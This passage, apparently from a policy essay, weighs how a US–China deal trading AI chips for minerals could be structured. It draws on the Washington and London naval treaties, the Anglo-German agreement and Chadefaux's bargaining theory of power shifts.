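Letting China buy only enough American chips to top up Huawei's output to a fixed total would reverse the incentives. Each chip Huawei made would mean one fewer American chip for Chinese buyers, so Beijing would have reason to hide production or move it to companies that the rule didn't count. Washington might like this rule because it would discourage China from expanding its chip industry, but Beijing would probably reject it for the same reason.

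A limit set as a share of Nvidia's output would be harder for China to influence, and Nvidia's published accounts would give both sides a starting point. But Washington could reduce that output by encouraging American companies to buy from Nvidia's competitors. The limit also doesn't depend on how much China needs the chips. If Huawei stalled at a million H100-equivalents, China could buy four times that amount from the United States, which would help it far more than the original terms did.

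Minerals raise the same difficulty. Suppose China promised to supply whatever gallium the United States couldn't get elsewhere. American officials would then gain by exaggerating the shortage, and American companies would have less reason to build refineries. Each side often controls, and can conceal, the quantities that best measure its need, so the difficulty of verifying them limits which ones a treaty can use to adjust its terms. Setting a minimum and a maximum would limit the gains from cheating. If American sales could never fall below 500,000 or rise above 2 million, for example, a false report could change them by at most 1.5 million.

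In Shenzhen, Trump suggested that China could buy Blackwell chips once Nvidia had something better. This resembles an indexed term, under which China could always buy chips a set distance behind Nvidia's best. Washington could easily check that distance, but the rule would not adjust for Huawei's progress.

### Exchanging in stages

Two sides that distrust each other can divide a large exchange into small steps. The United States could release 250,000 H100-equivalents each quarter, after a quarter's supply of gallium and rare earths reached American warehouses. If either side stopped, the other would lose at most one quarter's shipment.

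The Washington treaty similarly required disarmament in stages. The parties had six months after it took effect to disable most of the battleships they were giving up, and eighteen months to finish scrapping them. They could keep some older ships until replacements were ready, so no party had to leave a gap in its fleet.

Exchanging concessions in stages protects against sudden cheating better than against a slow shift in the balance. If Huawei's output grew quickly, each quarter's American chips would matter less to Beijing, until the minerals it sent were worth more to it than the chips. Beijing could then stop trading without having broken any earlier step. Washington would lose only a quarter's deliveries, but the rest of the agreement would be lost too. Some concessions, such as a first licence to buy EUV lithography machines, can't be divided into small steps.

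Negotiators may also disagree about who goes first, as US and Soviet negotiators did over the Baruch Plan. It would make sense for China to deliver first in a chips-for-minerals exchange, because chips outlast minerals.

### The ratio of 5 to 5 to 3

A fixed ratio limits each side to a set proportion of the other's strength. The Washington treaty set such a ratio for capital ships, meaning warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns with a bore wider than 8 inches. It also capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers.

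| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 to 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 to 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 3 to 5 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 to 5 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 to 5 |

A ratio favours the side that would otherwise lose ground. In 1922 that side was Britain, which had the world's largest navy but a smaller economy than the United States. According to *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011), the Royal Navy would soon have fallen behind. By accepting equality, Washington gave up a lead it could have built. In a 1930 speech, Secretary of State Henry Stimson recalled that America had destroyed the new battleships it was building and thirteen older ones.

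Japan accepted a lower limit than the United States because it would have done worse in an unrestricted race. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the chief Japanese delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the treaty would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat. In return for Japan's lower limit, the United States agreed not to strengthen its bases on most of its Pacific islands west of Hawaii, and Britain made the same promise for Hong Kong. These promises would have made it harder for American and British ships to fight near Japan.

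The ratio did not cover smaller warships. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. The powers extended their limits to these ships in London in 1930 and gave Japan a somewhat better ratio in some classes. Even so, Chadefaux notes, many right-wing politicians and army officers in Japan thought that signing was a betrayal of the country's growing influence. Someone tried to assassinate the prime minister, Hamaguchi, that year.

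Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time to end the Washington treaty on the earliest permitted date, according to UK Parliament records. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Ambassador Hiroshi Saito wrote that his government's basic policy included "the discontinuance of the ratio system". Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, expressed regret but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty (Hull, 1934, in *Statement of the Secretary of State*).

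Japan still offered to disarm. A newspaper report, *Naval Treaty Denounced*, quotes Saito as saying that Japan would discard half its navy if the three leading powers accepted a common maximum. If that maximum had been 157,500 tons of capital ships, half of Japan's allowance, the United States and Britain would have given up 70% of their allowances and lost their lead over Japan.

The ratio lasted thirteen years, so a weaker power will accept a ratio when its alternative is worse. Japan's rejection does not clearly prove that ratios fail when the balance shifts, because the American economy was still far larger than Japan's in 1934. Much of Japan's objection was to the formal inferiority visible in the numbers. Politicians could denounce a ratio of five to three more easily than they could explain what the freeze on American bases was worth.

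Britain tried a different kind of ratio with Germany in 1935. In the *Anglo-German Naval Agreement*, Germany promised to keep its fleet at 35% of Britain's "in all circumstances". The limit was an indexed term because it rose whenever Britain built more ships. The ratio favoured Germany at first because its fleet was well below the limit and had room to grow. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

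Washington might propose a similar ratio for computing power, where the United States leads China by an estimated 16 to one. If both countries' computing power doubled three times, the absolute gap would become eight times as large, but the American lead in models might stay at about half a year, because AI ability rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling of computing power. The ratio would lock in the American lead, so Beijing would have the same reason Japan had to ask for a common limit instead.

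### The escalator clause

In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* in London. Japan and Italy stayed out, as the American delegate Norman Davis told the Senate (Davis 1936, *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*). The treaty mainly limited the size of individual ships and guns, and it required each party to announce its building plans every year. It did not limit total tonnage or set a ratio between the fleets.

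Since an outsider could build whatever it liked, the treaty made some of its limits adjustable. Battleship guns could be no wider than 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any party to the Washington treaty failed to accept the 14-inch limit by April 1937 at the latest. A State Department telegram describes a British plan to ask Japan to accept 14 inches. Japan did not, and the limit rose to 16. The adjustment was easy to apply because everyone could see whether Japan had agreed, but it also let a country that had accepted no obligations raise everyone else's limit.

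Article 25, known as the escalator clause, let any party exceed the treaty's limits as far as it thought its security required if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke them. The party first had to notify and consult the other parties. After three months, all parties were free to exceed the limits.

A clause like this protects countries that comply with a treaty from a country that hasn't joined it. It is most useful to countries with the money and shipyards to respond quickly. The Washington treaty's suspension clause was narrower and let a party set aside most of its obligations during a war that affected its naval security.

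In early 1938, reports spread that Japan was building battleships far above the 35,000-ton limit. Time gave their size as 46,000 tons, while a question in the UK Parliament (1938) mentioned 43,000. The United States, Britain and France asked Japan whether the reports were true, and Japan refused to say. According to *Japan Going Ahead*, a newspaper report from that April, Japanese naval circles argued that a country with a weaker navy had to keep its plans secret.

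The United States wanted to use the clause but lacked proof. In March, Hull (1938) admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship that broke the limits. According to a State Department record of the talks, the French government had also been unable to confirm the reports, and its representative warned that abandoning the limit would have grave consequences for France.

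Hull thought Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstances, would be legally safer, but it only let a party depart from its announced building programme for the year. He agreed to use Article 25 and, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom*, proposed a new justification based on Japan's secrecy rather than on evidence about its ships. Since Japan would not provide information, he argued, the parties had no alternative but to accept the reports.

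On 30 June the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The First Lord of the Admiralty told the UK Parliament (1938) that this was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the three could agree on. Hull had wanted no limit. Britain announced that it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for now and hoped other European navies would do the same.

Japan's new *Yamato* class was more dangerous than the reports had suggested. The ships displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, well above even the revised limits. Japanese naval circles had said in April that they would have to build bigger ships if the treaty powers did, but Japan had already started work on the *Yamato* in 1937.

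The escalator clause succeeded in getting the parties to consult each other and set a new common limit, but it worked much less well as a measure of Japanese strength. An AI agreement that let one side suspend its obligations if the other secretly trained a powerful model would probably run into the same difficulty. The drafters could instead allow suspension if the other side refused to answer questions or admit inspectors, since both sides could observe a refusal. A government with good reasons for secrecy would then have to decide whether keeping the secret was worth risking the agreement.

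### Slowing the shift itself

All these devices adjust an agreement after the balance has changed. The rising side could instead agree to slow the shift. Chadefaux adds this option to the standard theory of the commitment problem. In his model, two countries divide a territory over two periods, and also the resources that decide who would win a war. The rising country can hand over some of those resources now, which makes it weaker later and so makes its promise of restraint believable.

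In the mine example with the steep decline, the declining country fights because its chance of winning a war would fall from 90% to 30%. Suppose the rising country gives up enough weapons that the declining country's chance falls only to 60%. The rising country could then expect only $30 million from a war next year, so the declining country could get up to $170 million by settling, the same as it would expect from fighting now. A slightly larger concession makes peace better for both countries, and the rising country gets nearly $30 million instead of the $10 million it would expect from a war today.

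Chadefaux proves that if countries can trade power freely in this way, bargaining in the model never breaks down, however large or sudden the shift. He concludes that a shift in power alone can't explain a war. Something must also have made it impossible or too costly to negotiate over the shift.

China could limit its purchases of chipmaking equipment or its new factory capacity in return for American AI chips. Epoch AI's forecast assumes that CXMT will raise its high-bandwidth memory production from 55,000 to 100,000 wafers a month during 2028. China could agree to stop at 55,000. Huawei is forecast to produce just under a million H100-equivalents with Chinese-made memory in 2028, so a million from the United States would more than replace the production China gave up.

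A rising side has reason to accept such terms if the declining side would otherwise attack it or withhold something it needs. It can also save money it would have spent on a race. Chadefaux writes that in the eighteenth century France's foreign minister, Choiseul, kept the French fleet at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. But if the declining side can't do much harm, the rising side does better by refusing and bargaining later from a stronger position. The United States already restricts most of the chips and equipment that China wants, so it has few new threats to make, though it could offer to relax the controls.

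China would also be trading a lasting advantage for one that Washington could withdraw. The United States could stop selling chips in a day, whereas a memory factory takes years to build. Delivering several years' worth of chips in advance would reduce this risk for Beijing, but Washington would then risk China building the factory anyway. The same problem would arise if Beijing asked Washington to delay new gallium refineries. American politicians would probably resist that request as much as Chinese leaders would resist a limit on memory factories.

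Chadefaux gives several more reasons why a rising side may refuse. Much of what makes a country strong also makes it rich, and he doubts that China would slow its economic growth to reassure its neighbours. Chip factories are a clear example, since the same production lines can serve phones and cars. A country that weakens itself relative to one rival also does so relative to others. A later government may undo the concession, and leaders who make one may suffer for it at home, as Hamaguchi's case suggests.

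Some kinds of strength, such as an engineer's knowledge of how to raise chip yields, are hard to give up. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems to, because knowledge usually needs physical equipment to have much effect. That assumption is reasonable for chipmaking but weaker for AI models, whose developers can easily copy new methods and files. A limit on factories could therefore slow China's chip output without stopping its models from improving.

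Chadefaux finds that bargaining can also fail when the rising country cares less about the future than the declining one, because it won't give up enough today for later gains. He suggests that autocratic leaders may be more patient than democratic ones, so a rising democracy facing a declining autocracy would be the most dangerous pair. He admits that patience is hard to measure. If he is right, bargaining over China's growth in chips should be easier than bargaining over a sudden American breakthrough in AI models.

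France and West Germany found a way to limit a shift in power without stopping growth. In 1951 they and their neighbours placed their coal and steel industries under a joint High Authority, which could monitor production and impose fines. West Germany could still become richer, but France would have early warning of any rearmament. Both governments accepted the same rules and wanted the trade that came with them. A joint authority over new chip factories and AI data centres would have to offer Washington and Beijing similar gains, and both would have to admit inspectors to sites they now treat as matters of national security.
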